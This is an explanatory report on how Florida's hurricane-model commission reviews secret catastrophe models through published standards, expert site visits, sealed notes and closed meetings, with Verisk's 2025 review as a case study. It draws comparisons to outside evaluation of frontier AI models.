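# Reviewing Secret Catastrophe Models: Lessons for Frontier AI Evaluation

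## What is a catastrophe model, and why do regulators review models they cannot publish?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates insured losses from rare disasters such as hurricanes or wildfires. Insurers use these models to set premiums, decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and check that one bad year would not bankrupt them. A few organizations, most of them private companies, build the models, and the companies keep the details secret.

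That secrecy is awkward for any state that regulates insurance prices. In 1995, Florida responded by creating the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (the Commission), a public panel of experts that judges hurricane models without publishing them. Companies that develop advanced AI also withhold information that outside reviewers want, for some of the same reasons, so Florida's three decades of practice are a useful comparison.

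### The parts of a model

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of US state insurance regulators, adopted a primer on catastrophe models in August 2025 and printed it with the minutes in its *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025). The primer divides a model into four modules.

The hazard module begins with an event catalog, a large set of simulated storms, each with a strength, a path and a yearly probability. Modelers draw on physics as well as the historical record, so the catalog includes plausible storms that nobody has yet seen. For each storm, the module computes a footprint, the wind speed at every place the storm touches, adjusted for terrain. The vulnerability module uses equations to calculate the expected damage to each kind of building at a given wind speed. The exposure module lists the properties the insurer covers, with their addresses,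 construction and insured values. Finally, the financial module applies deductibles and policy limits to the damage to calculate what the insurer pays.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology wants models to estimate the damage insurers pay for, which can differ from the damage an engineer finds. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) gives the example of a house that an engineer judges 55% damaged but structurally sound. A claims adjuster might call the same house a total loss, because a local ordinance requires owners to rebuild to code once damage passes 50%. A vulnerability equation therefore contains judgments about building law and claims handling that an outsider cannot work out from the physics of wind.

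A small example shows how the pieces combine. Take a $300,000 house that faces only two kinds of storm. A severe one has a yearly chance of 0.01 and does 40% damage; a moderate one has a yearly chance of 0.05 and does 5% damage. The expected yearly loss is

(0.01 × 0.40 × $300,000) + (0.05 × 0.05 × $300,000) = $1,200 + $750 = $1,950.

Dividing the expected yearly loss by the $300,000 of insured value gives the loss cost, which is $6.50 per $1,000. Loss cost leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit, so the premium will be higher. A real model does the same calculation on a larger scale. It adds up the losses from every simulated year in the catalog and divides by the number of years.

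Insurance terms reduce the expected loss from some storms more than others. A $6,000 deductible cuts the severe storm's share by 5%, from $1,200 to $1,140, and the moderate storm's share by 40%, from $750 to $450. The loss cost drops to $5.30. The storm probabilities matter more. If the severe storm's yearly chance is really 0.02, the expected loss before any deductible is $3,150 instead of $1,950, and it would take a very long storm record to tell which probability is right.

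### Why a few decades of claims are not enough

Car insurers can price from past claims because accidents are frequent. Suppose an actuary used the same method on thirty years of claims from the example house. The chance that no severe storm struck in that time is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If none did, and moderate storms struck at their average rate, the actuary would estimate losses of $750 a year, or a loss cost of $2.50 per $1,000. If one severe storm struck, the estimate would be $4,750 a year, or nearly $16 per $1,000. Neither loss cost is close to $6.50. NAIC makes the same point about real portfolios: pricing from past claims fell far short of the losses in the biggest storm of the 1990s, but may overstate future losses just after a large hurricane.

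In Florida the record was misleading as well as short. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) describes hurricane activity as coming in cycles of two or three decades, with many storms from the late 1940s through the late 1960s and far fewer in the 1970s and 1980s. Meanwhile people kept building, and the value of insured coastal property in the state rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. An insurer's recent claims history in 1990 therefore came from a period with fewer hurricanes and much less property to damage.

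Averages also don't show how large losses can be in a bad year, so insurers use the probable maximum loss, which is the loss that has a stated small probability, such as 1 in 100, of being exceeded in any year. The return period is the reciprocal of that probability, here 100 years. It is a long-run average, so two "hundred-year" losses can occur in consecutive years. Modelers can compute the probable maximum loss for the worst single event in a year or for all the year's events combined, so a quoted figure means little unless the reader knows which was used.

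If one insurer covers 10,000 houses like the example house, all in one county, the same storm hits them all. The insurer's expected loss is $19.5 million a year, but a single severe storm costs it $1.2 billion, or about sixty years of expected losses. Even an insurer that charged exactly the right price could fail if it did not know how much it would lose in a severe storm.

### Hurricane Andrew

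Real insurers learned this on August 24, 1992, when Hurricane Andrew hit near Homestead, south of Miami. Writers at the time called it a Category 4 storm, but it is now rated Category 5, the top of the scale (Insurance Journal, *When Andrew Returns*, 2026). Insured losses came to $15.5 billion. Lecomte and Gahagan quote a rating agency as saying that many weather experts had believed the worst possible US hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. They count nine insurers that the storm directly made insolvent, and a tenth that failed when the state's guaranty fund charged it a share of the others' unpaid claims. Allstate, then the second-largest US home insurer, survived only with its parent company's help. Allstate paid out $1.9 billion, which was $500 million more than all its Florida profits over 53 years, according to IPCC's *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*.

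Karen Clark had developed the first catastrophe model more than five years before Hurricane Andrew and founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) to sell it. She told Johnson (2017), in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, that AIR had only about 30 clients when the storm hit. Most insurers estimated disaster risk by rules of thumb, according to Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997). Within hours of landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma, writing for AIR, recall that the industry mostly did not believe the estimate.

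The story makes modeling look good, and modelers have told it ever since. But it covers only one storm and one estimate, which was 16% too low even though it was given as an upper figure, and which beat the alternatives because they were very inaccurate. Clark's stronger argument was about frequency. In Clark (1992), *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, published that November, she insisted that Andrew was neither a freak nor the "Big One", and that insurers should expect multibillion-dollar hurricane losses every few years.

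Insurers quickly adopted the models and acted on them. By early 1993, 39 companies intended to cancel or not renew 844,433 Florida policies, and Lecomte and Gahagan list new information from catastrophe models among the reasons. Yet in 1998 they still called the models "unproven". Florida's regulators therefore had to decide how far to trust programs that supported higher prices and had very little track record, and whose owners would not make them public.

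### What the Commission's acceptance does in law

The Florida Legislature gave the technical part of that decision to specialists. The law it passed in 1995, now section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), starts from the rule that home insurance rates must be neither excessive nor inadequate. It tells the Commission to evaluate computer models, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". Such conflicts evidently existed, since a model could be referred to the Commission in its first year after the state's insurance department had rejected it.

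The Commission is meant to have twelve unpaid members. Some serve because of the office they hold, such as the state's insurance consumer advocate and its director of emergency management. One should be an actuary employed by a sizable home insurer, and five should be full-time faculty at state universities, in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design, meteorology and structural engineering. In November 2025, the Commission's report listed five vacant seats, including the meteorologist's and the statistician's, although the separate team of outside experts who inspect the models was in place.

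When the Commission finds a model acceptable, it means that a named version meets all its published standards and that insurers may use that version in rate filings, the documents they submit to justify their prices. They may keep using a model for 120 days after the acceptance expires. In a Florida hurricane filing, an insurer "shall employ and may not modify or adjust" the methods and models that the Commission has found accurate or reliable, so it cannot run an accepted model and then scale up the result. This ban matters because different models can produce quite different losses from the same list of houses, and NAIC notes that companies often respond by choosing the settings that best fit their own portfolios, adjusting the output or combining several models.

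Even when an insurer uses an accepted model, the Office of Insurance Regulation and the state's Financial Services Commission keep final authority over its rates, and the law allows evidence that the insurer applied an accepted method wrongly. The state must also use accepted methods, where feasible, to set premiums for the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, its own reinsurance program. By November 2025, six modeling organizations (the companies or universities that build models and submit them for review) had models that met the 2023 standards.

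### Public business and trade secrets

All this is government business, which Florida conducts unusually openly. Under the state constitution, anyone may inspect a public body's records and attend its meetings. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019) notes that the legal definition of a public record includes "data processing software". If a public body breaks the open-meetings law, its decision is void and its members may face civil or criminal penalties. Only the Legislature can create an exemption, by a two-thirds vote of each chamber and with a stated reason.

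So a company that gave its model to the Commission risked revealing it to competitors. The Senate's staff wrote that if all the internal information of a model became public, a rival could replicate it and the owner "would lose the entirety of its value". That is probably too strong, since customers also pay for updates and support, and the analysis offers no evidence for it. Clark, who now runs a different modeling company, told Johnson that traditional models, which compete with hers, are "black boxes" and that opening them to users would make them better. Still, a company that had spent years fitting damage equations to claims data would understandably not want to disclose them at a public hearing.

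For its first ten years the Commission had no exemption, so it published detailed standards and questioned companies in open meetings about whatever was not secret. For the secret parts, it hired a Professional Team of outside experts, who visited the company's offices, checked the model against the standards, and reported back in an open hearing. The members therefore voted partly on the experts' word about material they could not discuss confidentially themselves.

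In 2005 the Legislature made trade secrets used in designing and constructing a hurricane model confidential when a private company gave them to the Commission, the Office of Insurance Regulation or the consumer advocate. It also allowed the Commission to close the part of a meeting in which it discussed them.

New exemptions in Florida normally expire after five years unless the Legislature acts, so lawmakers revisited this one repeatedly. In 2010 they replaced the original definition of a trade secret, which came from a statute on theft, with the one in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. They also required the Commission to record closed meetings in full, and exempted the recordings from disclosure. The Florida Senate's *Open Government Sunset Review/Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* gives the votes as 37 to 1 and 113 to 0. In 2014, when the Commission took on flood models, the Legislature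 extended the protection to them. In 2019 it made the exemptions permanent.

Under the definition in force since 2010, a trade secret is information, such as a formula, program, method or process, that meets two conditions. It must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A damage equation fitted to private claims data would normally qualify, while a wind formula from a published journal would not. Neither condition depends on how much the information matters to the people paying the premiums. California, by contrast, has a law that opens rate filings to public inspection.

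The Florida exemptions cover what the Commission hears but not its decisions. Under its own principles, the Commission may not take official action in a closed meeting and must vote on every finding by public roll call.

### Frontier AI models and outside evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it. In third-party evaluation, people outside the company test or review the model or the developer's claims about its safety. For instance, an evaluator might test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, or check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusion that the model is safe to release.

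Anyone with an account can prompt a released AI model, but that shows only how the finished product behaves. Only the developer has the training data and methods, the full results of its internal tests, and the unreleased versions. Some of this is commercially valuable, like a damage equation, and some would also be dangerous if it spread. For example, someone who stole the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, could run it without the developer's safeguards.

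## How does Florida inspect a secret hurricane model behind closed doors?

Florida reviews hurricane models in rounds, one for each new edition of its standards, and each round takes most of a year. The current round has just begun, and companies had to submit their models by Monday, November 2, 2026. According to the calendar that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology published in November 2025, the Commission will discuss the submissions in January 2027. Its outside experts, the Professional Team, will visit the companies between January and April, with return visits in April or May if needed. The Commission will vote between May and July.

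The previous round ended in June 2025. One of the models came from Verisk, which now owns AIR, the company that Karen Clark founded. Verisk's review is a useful example because the experts disagreed about part of the model, and the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) records much of what happened. Verisk had to meet the 2023 standards, but the review stages were the same as in the 2025 rules described here.

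### The submission and the first public meeting

The Commission's published requirements have four parts. Standards are conditions the model must meet, disclosures are questions the company must answer in public, forms are tables of results it must fill in, and audit items are things the Professional Team will inspect on site. The company's submission covers every standard, disclosure and form for one named version of the model, and specialists such as an engineer and an actuary sign to certify their parts. Once the Commission accepts a model, it posts the final submission on its website, and anyone can request the original under the public records law.

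The company leaves trade secrets out of this document, but it can't cite them as a reason to leave a disclosure blank. The Commission writes the disclosures so that a company can answer them without revealing secrets, and it doesn't accept a promise to show the material to the Professional Team as a complete answer. To show that it meets a standard, the company may describe its secret evidence in general terms and explain how that evidence supports compliance. It may also withhold a few forms from the document, including one that tests whether loss costs change sensibly with a house's construction, location and deductible.

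The Professional Team and state staff read each company's submission and draft a list of deficiencies (gaps or contradictions in the paperwork) and a list of issues (questions about how the model works and whether its theory is sound). The Commission amends the lists and votes on them in a public meeting. If a company misses the deadline for correcting its deficiencies, the Commission ends the review, and the company must wait for the next edition of the standards, normally two years later. The company addresses the issues during the visit and again before the Commission votes on the model.

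On January 3, 2025, the Commission listed three deficiencies for Verisk. The company had left out its analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael, part of an answer about building damage, and the total number of damage equations in the model. It supplied all three on time. The Commission also raised one issue, asking whether Verisk had used artificial intelligence anywhere and, if so, how. Verisk replied that it had not used AI in developing this version and offered to discuss its plans for future versions in the closed meeting.

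The Commission may not use an issue to make one company publish more than its competitors. If members think the public should have the answer, they must require every company to disclose it. Something similar happened with AI, which has a new standard in the 2025 edition. The rule is fair to the companies but slow. The Commission doesn't plan to revise the standards again until 2027, so if members think of a new question in January 2027, they can't require a public answer in the current round.

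### The pre-visit letter

A company gets at least two months' notice of its visit. The Professional Team also sends it a letter with questions about its submission to help it prepare, but the team can ask about anything else during the visit. The company can request one conference call to clarify the questions, which is its only scheduled chance to talk to the team directly before the visit. Otherwise, companies, team members and Commission members must communicate through staff at the State Board of Administration, the agency that houses the Commission.

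Verisk's letter had 34 items, many of them about results that looked odd. For example, average loss costs in some counties were lower for wood-frame homes than for masonry ones, although masonry should normally do better in a hurricane. Verisk explained that the masonry homes in those counties were more likely to predate the Florida Building Code, and showed the team the proportions of older and newer homes. The team also asked why loss costs had fallen in Gulf County but risen in neighboring Franklin County. The model can use a single point to represent all the homes in a ZIP code, and after a data update these points had moved inland in Gulf County and toward the coast in Franklin County.

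Anyone can read and judge those explanations, but other answers are missing from the public report. For one insurer, modeled and actual losses from Hurricane Ivan in 2004 were about $6 million and $48 million, and the team asked Verisk to justify the disagreement between modeled and actual losses throughout the table. According to the report, the team reviewed the original, unscaled losses and discussed where the differences came from. The public can therefore see that the experts raised an important question, but not whether Verisk had a good answer.

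Five items followed up on the 2023 review, after which Verisk was supposed to improve its code reviews, staff training and automation of the forms. The automation turned out to be incomplete. Verisk had written new scripts to fill in the forms, but it still loaded the historical storms into its software by hand, and it loaded the wrong set. On March 20, four days before the visit, it provided corrected versions of four forms. The team's letter had asked about surprising storm losses in one of these forms. That question may have led Verisk to find the mistake, though the report doesn't establish this.

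### The visit

The Professional Team has experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computer science. The State Board of Administration contracts with each expert individually and had eleven on its list in November 2025. Only some of them go on each visit. Commission members may attend as observers if the Commission approves, and they can question the company in separate meetings. They may not discuss the model among themselves during a visit, because a private conversation between two members about a coming decision can count as an illegal meeting under Florida's open-meetings law.

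The visit to Verisk began on March 24, 2025. Five experts took part and a sixth observed, joined by one staff member and two people from the Commission. Nearly fifty people attended for Verisk, including three outside reviewers. Verisk's group was this large partly because the rules require someone responsible for each part of the model to be available to answer questions.

The company has to show the experts everything behind its submission, including the secrets. They can examine source code and data, the insurance claims the company has received since its last submission, and the results of any engineering tests. They also see the model run live under their control and supervision, so that the company can't present results from a version it adjusted to look good. If the Commission has accepted an earlier version of the model, the experts concentrate on what has changed and check selected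 parts of the rest.

At Verisk, the reviewers read the code for the wind calculation and for updates to how the model accounts for building and roof age. They watched a demonstration of the settings that insurers use for Florida rate filings. They also asked what Verisk had learned from Hurricane Ian, which struck in 2022. Verisk had added Ian to the storm record that informs its estimate of how often severe hurricanes strike. But it had no new claims data for individual properties, only industry loss estimates by county, and these did not lead it to change its damage equations.

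Verisk explained and corrected another error, found during the visit, in a form that shows the damage from a single hypothetical storm. Six days before the visit, it had reported a different mistake in the same form for its previous model, which the Commission had already accepted. Both Verisk's final check and the previous review had missed that mistake.

All these corrections were to the paperwork. Verisk did not change the model after submitting it, so the visit did not change the loss costs that Florida homeowners would pay for. The paperwork still matters, because two of the faulty forms compare the model's losses with historical ones, and people outside the company rely on them.

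### What the experts may not do

If the experts find that a model fails a standard, they may comment on the company's proposed correction but may not tell the company how to fix the problem. The Commission doesn't give a reason for this rule, but one advantage is that the experts don't audit their own ideas.

The company can correct the fault during the visit. If it needs longer, it has seven days to request a second visit and then up to sixty days to send revised documents. For each error, the company must explain how it found the error, why it occurred and how it will avoid similar ones. It must also report any errors it discovers after the experts leave. If the company thinks the experts are wrong about a standard, it can argue its case before the Commission, or withdraw and wait for the next edition.

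The other, stranger restriction is that the experts report whether, in their opinion, the model complies with each standard, but are not supposed to "opine or draw conclusions about the appropriateness" of the model or any part of it. This is reasonable when a standard requires something like an up-to-date list of ZIP codes. But some standards require a method to be theoretically sound or consistent with current science, and it is hard to see how an expert could check that without judging whether the method is appropriate.

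The experts faced this difficulty when they examined how Verisk calculates the wind at ground level. The model starts with the wind higher up in the storm and adjusts it for factors such as height, the storm's forward motion, friction from the land, and gusts. The order of the adjustments can change the result. Suppose the wind is 100 mph, forward motion adds 10 mph, and friction removes 20%. Adding the forward motion first gives 88 mph, while applying the friction first gives 90 mph.

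The code did what Verisk's documentation said, so the experts were asking whether the method itself was right. In an example they looked at, a different order produced higher winds, which would normally mean higher losses. They also reviewed a comparison with about 1,900 wind observations from 39 storms, in which Verisk's order had a smaller typical error and less bias than the alternative.

This comparison supports Verisk, but perhaps only weakly. Verisk had calibrated part of its friction calculation against observed winds, presumably with its own order in place. If so, changing the order without recalibrating would make the fit worse even if the new order represented the physics better. A fairer test would recalibrate the model for each order and compare the versions on storms that Verisk had not used for calibration. The public report does not mention such a test.

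The experts had not agreed by March 27, when the visit was due to end and people had to travel. The Commission's chair gave them another day, and they continued online on April 3, this time with Verisk's chief research officer present. The experts still disagreed. Their report marked the relevant standard as verified, but added that they had "disparate opinions regarding verification" and would discuss the matter with the Commission in the closed meeting. They also asked that Verisk present its wind calculation there.

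The report lists "YES" for all 35 standards, so someone who read only the verdicts wouldn't know that the experts disagreed. It also doesn't identify who disagreed or give their reasons. The current rules require the final report to note and explain differences of opinion, but the experts can't publicly explain reasons that depend on trade secrets.

### Notebooks, envelopes and the public report

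At the end of a visit, the experts hold an exit briefing and give the company a draft of their report. The company can point out factual errors. If the experts disagree that a statement is wrong, they keep it but begin it with "In the opinion of the Professional Team".

The company can also remove anything that it considers a trade secret, and the experts can't overrule the company. But if they don't believe that a removed passage is a trade secret, they seal it in an envelope, and the team leader writes the date and time and signs across the seal. State staff store the envelope securely and open it at the Commission's closed meeting, where the members can read the passage. The staff then reseal it and keep it until the state's record-keeping schedule allows them to destroy it.

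This arrangement is clever because the experts can finish their report without first winning an argument about trade secret law, and the company can't hide a disputed passage from the Commission by calling it secret. But the public loses information, because the published version omits disputed passages even if the company's claim to secrecy is weak. The experts must at least indicate where they have removed something.

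Everyone on the state's side takes notes in workbooks that the staff provide, or on the company's own materials. The company reviews the workbooks and removes any pages it thinks contain secrets, and the staff seal these pages in a signed envelope for the closed meeting. At the end of the visit, the experts, the staff and any Commission members attest that they have deleted all secret files and digital notes from their computers and emptied the recycle bin. For a remote review, they must also send back all printed materials by overnight delivery within one business day and confirm in writing that they kept no copies.

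These precautions depend partly on trust, since an attestation doesn't prove that somebody deleted a file. The experts have also signed confidentiality agreements, and misusing a trade secret can lead to damages or, in some cases, a felony charge. Because of the precautions, the experts go home without the evidence for their conclusions, so they may have to ask the company to show it to them again if somebody later questions a finding.

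The resulting report on Verisk is 93 pages long and goes through every standard and audit item. Most entries begin with "Reviewed" or "Discussed". One records that the team reviewed a scatter plot of modeled damage against damage in actual claims, but the report doesn't include the plot or any measure of how well the two agreed. Some entries are more informative. For example, readers can learn that the updates to the model raised the statewide average loss cost by 8.1%, and that the largest contribution, 7.7%, came from changes to the storm record and the catalog of simulated storms.

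Another review that spring took only one visit. The experts spent four days at Impact Forecasting, a rival modeling company, from April 22 to 25, as long as they had planned to spend at Verisk. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on that visit gives no later date.

### The closed meeting

A few weeks or months after the visit, the company appears before the Commission. It first gives a public overview of the model and explains what has changed. Then the staff clear the room for the closed meeting, where the company shows its trade secrets. Only Commission members, staff, the Professional Team and the company's representatives may stay.

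People in the room may not have phones, laptops or briefcases within reach, except for equipment the company needs or the Commission needs for members attending remotely. Staff check the telephone lines and microphones, and ask anyone outside to move away from the room. The company hands out eighteen numbered copies of its slides and secret forms, then collects them and everyone's notes before anybody leaves. During breaks, people may not talk about what they have heard.

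The company must cover a required set of material, so it can't present only what is most flattering. It must present the slides it showed the experts for a fixed list of audit items, drawn from as many as fourteen of the standards, and go through its secret forms in detail. It must also cover any issues from the January meeting that involve trade secrets, and anything else the experts have recommended. The one important exception is material that its contracts with third parties forbid it to disclose.

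Members ask the company about its secrets, and the experts are there to confirm that the answers match what they saw on site. This check is useful because few members could tell on their own if the company had changed its account. If the company presents secret information that differs significantly from what the experts reviewed, the Commission must suspend the review until the experts have examined it.

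In the closed part of the meeting, the members may discuss only trade secrets and any public information they need to understand those secrets. The company must then repeat that public information in the open part. The closed part doesn't need a quorum because the members don't vote there. Nobody makes a transcript, so whatever Verisk told the members about its wind calculation is only on the confidential recording.

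### The vote and the appeal

The public can then return. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Notice of Meeting/Workshop Hearing* (2025) invited everyone to attend the June 2025 meeting in person, online or by telephone. The chair reads out the title of each standard, and the company must explain, with evidence, how its model complies. The experts comment, and the members ask questions.

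The members discuss the standards one by one but usually vote on them in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computer standards. Any member can ask for a separate vote on a single standard. Members who are present may abstain only if they have a conflict of interest. Seven members make a quorum, and in November 2025 only seven of the twelve seats were filled. A majority of the members present decides each vote, and a model that fails any standard is not acceptable.

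The public part can be quick. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Agenda* (2025) allotted 20 minutes to the overview of one model on June 11 and two hours to the closed meeting. The public review and votes were given an hour and a half, or about two and a half minutes for each of the 35 standards. Verisk's session the next morning was also four and a quarter hours long overall. The members would have needed much longer if the experts had not already spent days on each model.

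Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025) reports that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology approved all six models in the round. In a letter to Verisk dated June 19, the Commission (2025) confirmed that version 3.0.0 of Verisk's model was acceptable until November 1, 2027, including on a newer release of the software that runs it. The perfect pass rate alone isn't good evidence of whether the review is a formality, because companies know the standards in advance, can correct faults before the vote, and can withdraw if they expect to fail.

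A company whose model fails has thirty days to appeal in writing to the Commission itself, which must hold a public meeting within sixty days and vote on whether to reconsider. The company can bring new data, and can present any secrets in another closed meeting. The members then vote separately on each reopened standard. These may include standards the model passed the first time, if the new information casts doubt on those results. If the model fails again, the decision is final, and the company must wait for the next edition of the standards.

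## What must a hurricane model show to be accepted, and what if it later changes?

Companies in the current round must meet 38 standards, three more than Verisk faced in the last round. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology also significantly revised 31 of the older standards, changing what a company must do or show and not just the wording. It left the other four largely alone. The standards fall into six groups.

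| Group | Standards | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Scope of the model, staff qualifications, use of AI, editing of the submission |
| Meteorological | 6 | The historical storm record, storm frequency and strength, winds |
| Statistical | 6 | Fit to historical data, sensitivity, uncertainty, past losses |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, extra living costs, protection such as shutters |
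| Actuarial | 8 | Deductibles, policy limits, loss costs, probable maximum loss |
| Computer/information | 10 | Design, documentation, testing and security of the software |

A model that fails one of the 38 standards fails the review, however well it does on the others. The Commission doesn't weight the standards, so the one that requires a careful edit of the submission formally counts as much as the one that requires the model to reproduce past losses, though a company can correct typing errors before the vote. It makes sense not to let strengths offset weaknesses, because a model that doubles the damage from every storm also doubles the loss cost, no matter how good its meteorology is.

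### One standard taken apart

Standard V-1, on damage to buildings, shows how the parts of the requirements fit together. The standard itself is a list of six short conditions. For example, the company must derive its damage equations from insurance claims and engineering analysis, and support the analysis with laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms. The equations must cover damage from wind, flying debris and water that gets into the building, but not from flooding or storm surge.

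In the eighteen disclosures that follow, the company explains to the public how it built the equations. It must give the lowest wind speed that causes any damage in the model and justify the choice. It must also describe any claims data it has received since its last accepted model and, if it didn't use them, explain why.

The experts then inspect 22 audit items on site, many of which give more detail on the subject of a public disclosure. For example, the public learns how many insurers and policies the claims data cover and how large the losses were. The experts also see the number of claims and locations for each storm, the data themselves, and an explanation of anything the company altered or filled in. They check how well the damage equations fit the claims and at what level of damage the model assumes a total loss, which is the question raised by the house that an engineer judged 55%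 damaged.

Finally, the public Form V-1 shows some of what each company's secret equations produce. Every company applies its equations to the same sample of buildings and the same wind speeds in 96 ZIP Codes. Because the Commission supplies the winds, any disagreement between two companies comes from how they estimate damage, not how they model storms.

### Reproducing past losses

Standard S-5 comes closest to directly testing the whole model. The model must estimate the losses from past hurricanes "in an unbiased manner", and the company must show this with claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, Florida's state-backed insurer of last resort. The storms must include Irma, Michael and Ian and, where data are available, Helene and Milton, which both struck in 2024.

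In the public Form S-4, the company compares modeled and actual losses for several sets of claims, breaks the results down by features such as construction, coverage or county, and plots modeled losses against actual ones. Form S-1 contains the same kind of comparison for Citizens, but the company may keep it secret. For both forms, the model has to generate the winds itself, because a comparison that used a published map of a storm's winds would test only the damage equations.

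The Commission sets no maximum error. A model is unbiased if its errors aren't consistently too high or too low, so it can be far off on one storm, as Verisk's was for one insurer in Hurricane Ivan, and still pass. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because the losses from any one storm depend on details that no model captures. But without a set limit, whether a model passes depends on the judgment of the experts and the members.

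A bigger weakness is that S-5 doesn't require the company to set claims aside for testing. The company has to use claims to build its damage equations, and it may use the same claims again to show that the model reproduces past losses. If it does, a good match is partly the result of having fitted the equations to those claims. Claims from recent storms such as Helene and Milton provide a genuine test if the company has not yet used them in its equations. For the storm statistics, another form at least shows any overlap, because the company must list the years of data it used to fit each probability distribution and the years it used to check it.

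The company also uses past storms to check the model's long-run average loss. It estimates the losses if historical hurricanes struck recent insured property, for instance if Andrew's winds hit homes insured in 2025. The average yearly loss from these storms should be close to the average from the model's much larger catalog of simulated storms. Standard S-6 requires the difference to be statistically reasonable, and the company publishes a 95% confidence interval for it.

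Even the full storm record is short for this purpose. The Commission's reference set covers 125 years and includes only three hurricanes that struck Florida at Category 5. The state had no landfalling hurricanes in 74 of those years, one in 31, two in 16 and three in 4, an average of 0.6 a year. If hurricanes arrived independently at that rate, a Poisson distribution would give about 69 years with none, 41 with one, 12 with two and 3 with three or more.

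The real record has more quiet years and more busy years than a model without clustering would predict, which suggests that hurricanes come in clusters. But by the usual chi-square test, a mismatch this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time even if they didn't. Companies could therefore claim that either kind of model fits the record, although a model with clustering would show insurers more years with several hurricanes. The Commission warns that the chi-square test may not be rigorous enough to show that a model is reasonable, and expects companies to support their choices with other methods too.

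### Finding out which inputs matter

A company must also perform a sensitivity analysis (Standard S-2), which measures how strongly each input affects the loss. Standard S-3 requires an uncertainty analysis, which measures how much of the spread in the loss comes from not knowing each input exactly.

The company has to vary all the inputs at once because they can interact. Suppose doubling either of two inputs doubles the loss. Someone who tested them separately would see a 100% increase each time and might expect a 200% increase from doubling both. If the effects multiply, the increase is 300%.

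Form S-6 is an experiment of this kind. The Commission supplies 100 random combinations of inputs for each of hurricane categories 1, 3 and 5. The inputs include the pressure at the storm's center, its forward speed, and its radius of maximum wind, which is the distance from the center to the strongest winds. Each storm moves due west across the coast near Miami and over a grid with 682 points on land. Every point has an identical single-story masonry house, insured for $100,000. The company calculates the total loss for all 300 storms.

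A regression then gives each input a standardized coefficient. A coefficient of 0.94 means that when the input rises by one standard deviation, the loss rises by 0.94 of its own standard deviation. For the uncertainty analysis, the company calculates the expected percentage reduction. For an input X and a loss L, this is

1 − E[Var(L | X)] / Var(L),

or the share of the variance in L that would disappear, on average, if somebody told the company the value of X.

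The Professional Team ran a demonstration using its own stand-in for a company's damage equations. In Category 1 storms, the most important input was the one that sets the shape of the wind field, which accounted for 38% of the variance. In Category 5 storms, it was the radius of maximum wind, with a coefficient of 0.94 and 89% of the variance. This is probably partly because the experiment varied the radius in Category 5 storms from 5 to 25 miles, but central pressure only from 900 to 920 millibars. The Commission notes that individual companies' results may differ significantly from the demonstration.

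Such results can help a company decide what to work on. Better data on the size of severe storms would reduce its uncertainty more than better data on their forward speed, which accounted for almost none of the variance. The company must take "appropriate action" on what it finds, and must justify doing nothing. At present only new modelers, and companies whose changes to the wind calculation could affect the analysis, have to submit Form S-6. The others show the experts their own analyses. The 2027 standards will require every company to complete the form.

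Neither standard limits how uncertain a loss cost may be. The only numerical limit in this group, in Standard S-4, covers only the error from random sampling. The company must simulate enough years of storms to keep that standard error below 2.5% of the loss cost in each county. The $300,000 house from the earlier example has an expected yearly loss of $1,950, with a standard deviation of about $12,400, so the standard error after n simulated years is $12,400/√n. Getting that below 2.5% of $1,950 takes roughly 65,000 simulated years.

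A computer can easily simulate 65,000 years. But if the model gives the severe storm a yearly chance of 0.01 and the true chance is 0.02, simulating more years will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### Loss costs that make sense

Some of the tests don't need hurricane data. Under Standard A-8, loss costs must move in the right direction when one thing about a house changes and everything else stays the same. They must fall when the deductible rises, as they did for the example house, and they can't rise when construction quality, storm protection or building code enforcement improves.

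The Commission treats other patterns as general tendencies. Loss costs should normally be lower for masonry homes than for wood-frame ones, for newer homes than for older ones, and for inland counties than for coastal ones. A company has to justify any exceptions, so the experts asked Verisk about the counties where wood-frame homes had the lower average loss cost.

For Form A-6, the company places imaginary buildings at the same locations around the state and varies their features. One wood-frame house, built in 1989 and insured for $100,000, appears with six deductibles from zero to $10,000. Another set compares weak and strong houses. The weak wood-frame house was built in 1980 and has a gable roof, small nails, and unprotected windows and doors. The strong one was built in 2007 and has a hip roof, larger nails, metal straps that hold the roof to the walls, and protected windows and doors.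 The company calculates a loss cost for each house at each location and plots the results, so a reversal is easy to spot.

These tests are good at catching programming mistakes, because a loss cost that rises with the deductible has to be wrong, but they can't show that the losses are the right size. If somebody halved every loss cost in a model, the strong house would still cost less to insure than the weak one, and Form A-6 would look as sensible as before. The comparison with real claims is meant to catch that kind of error.

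### Software and artificial intelligence

The largest group of standards concerns software, because a model with sound equations can still contain bad code. Under CI-1, which is new, the company must be able to trace each feature from the written requirement through the design and the code to the tests. It shows the experts this in a "code dive", a guided walk through one feature from beginning to end. The company prepares some code dives in advance, but the experts can ask for others during the visit. CI-7 requires people other than the original programmers to take part in testing.

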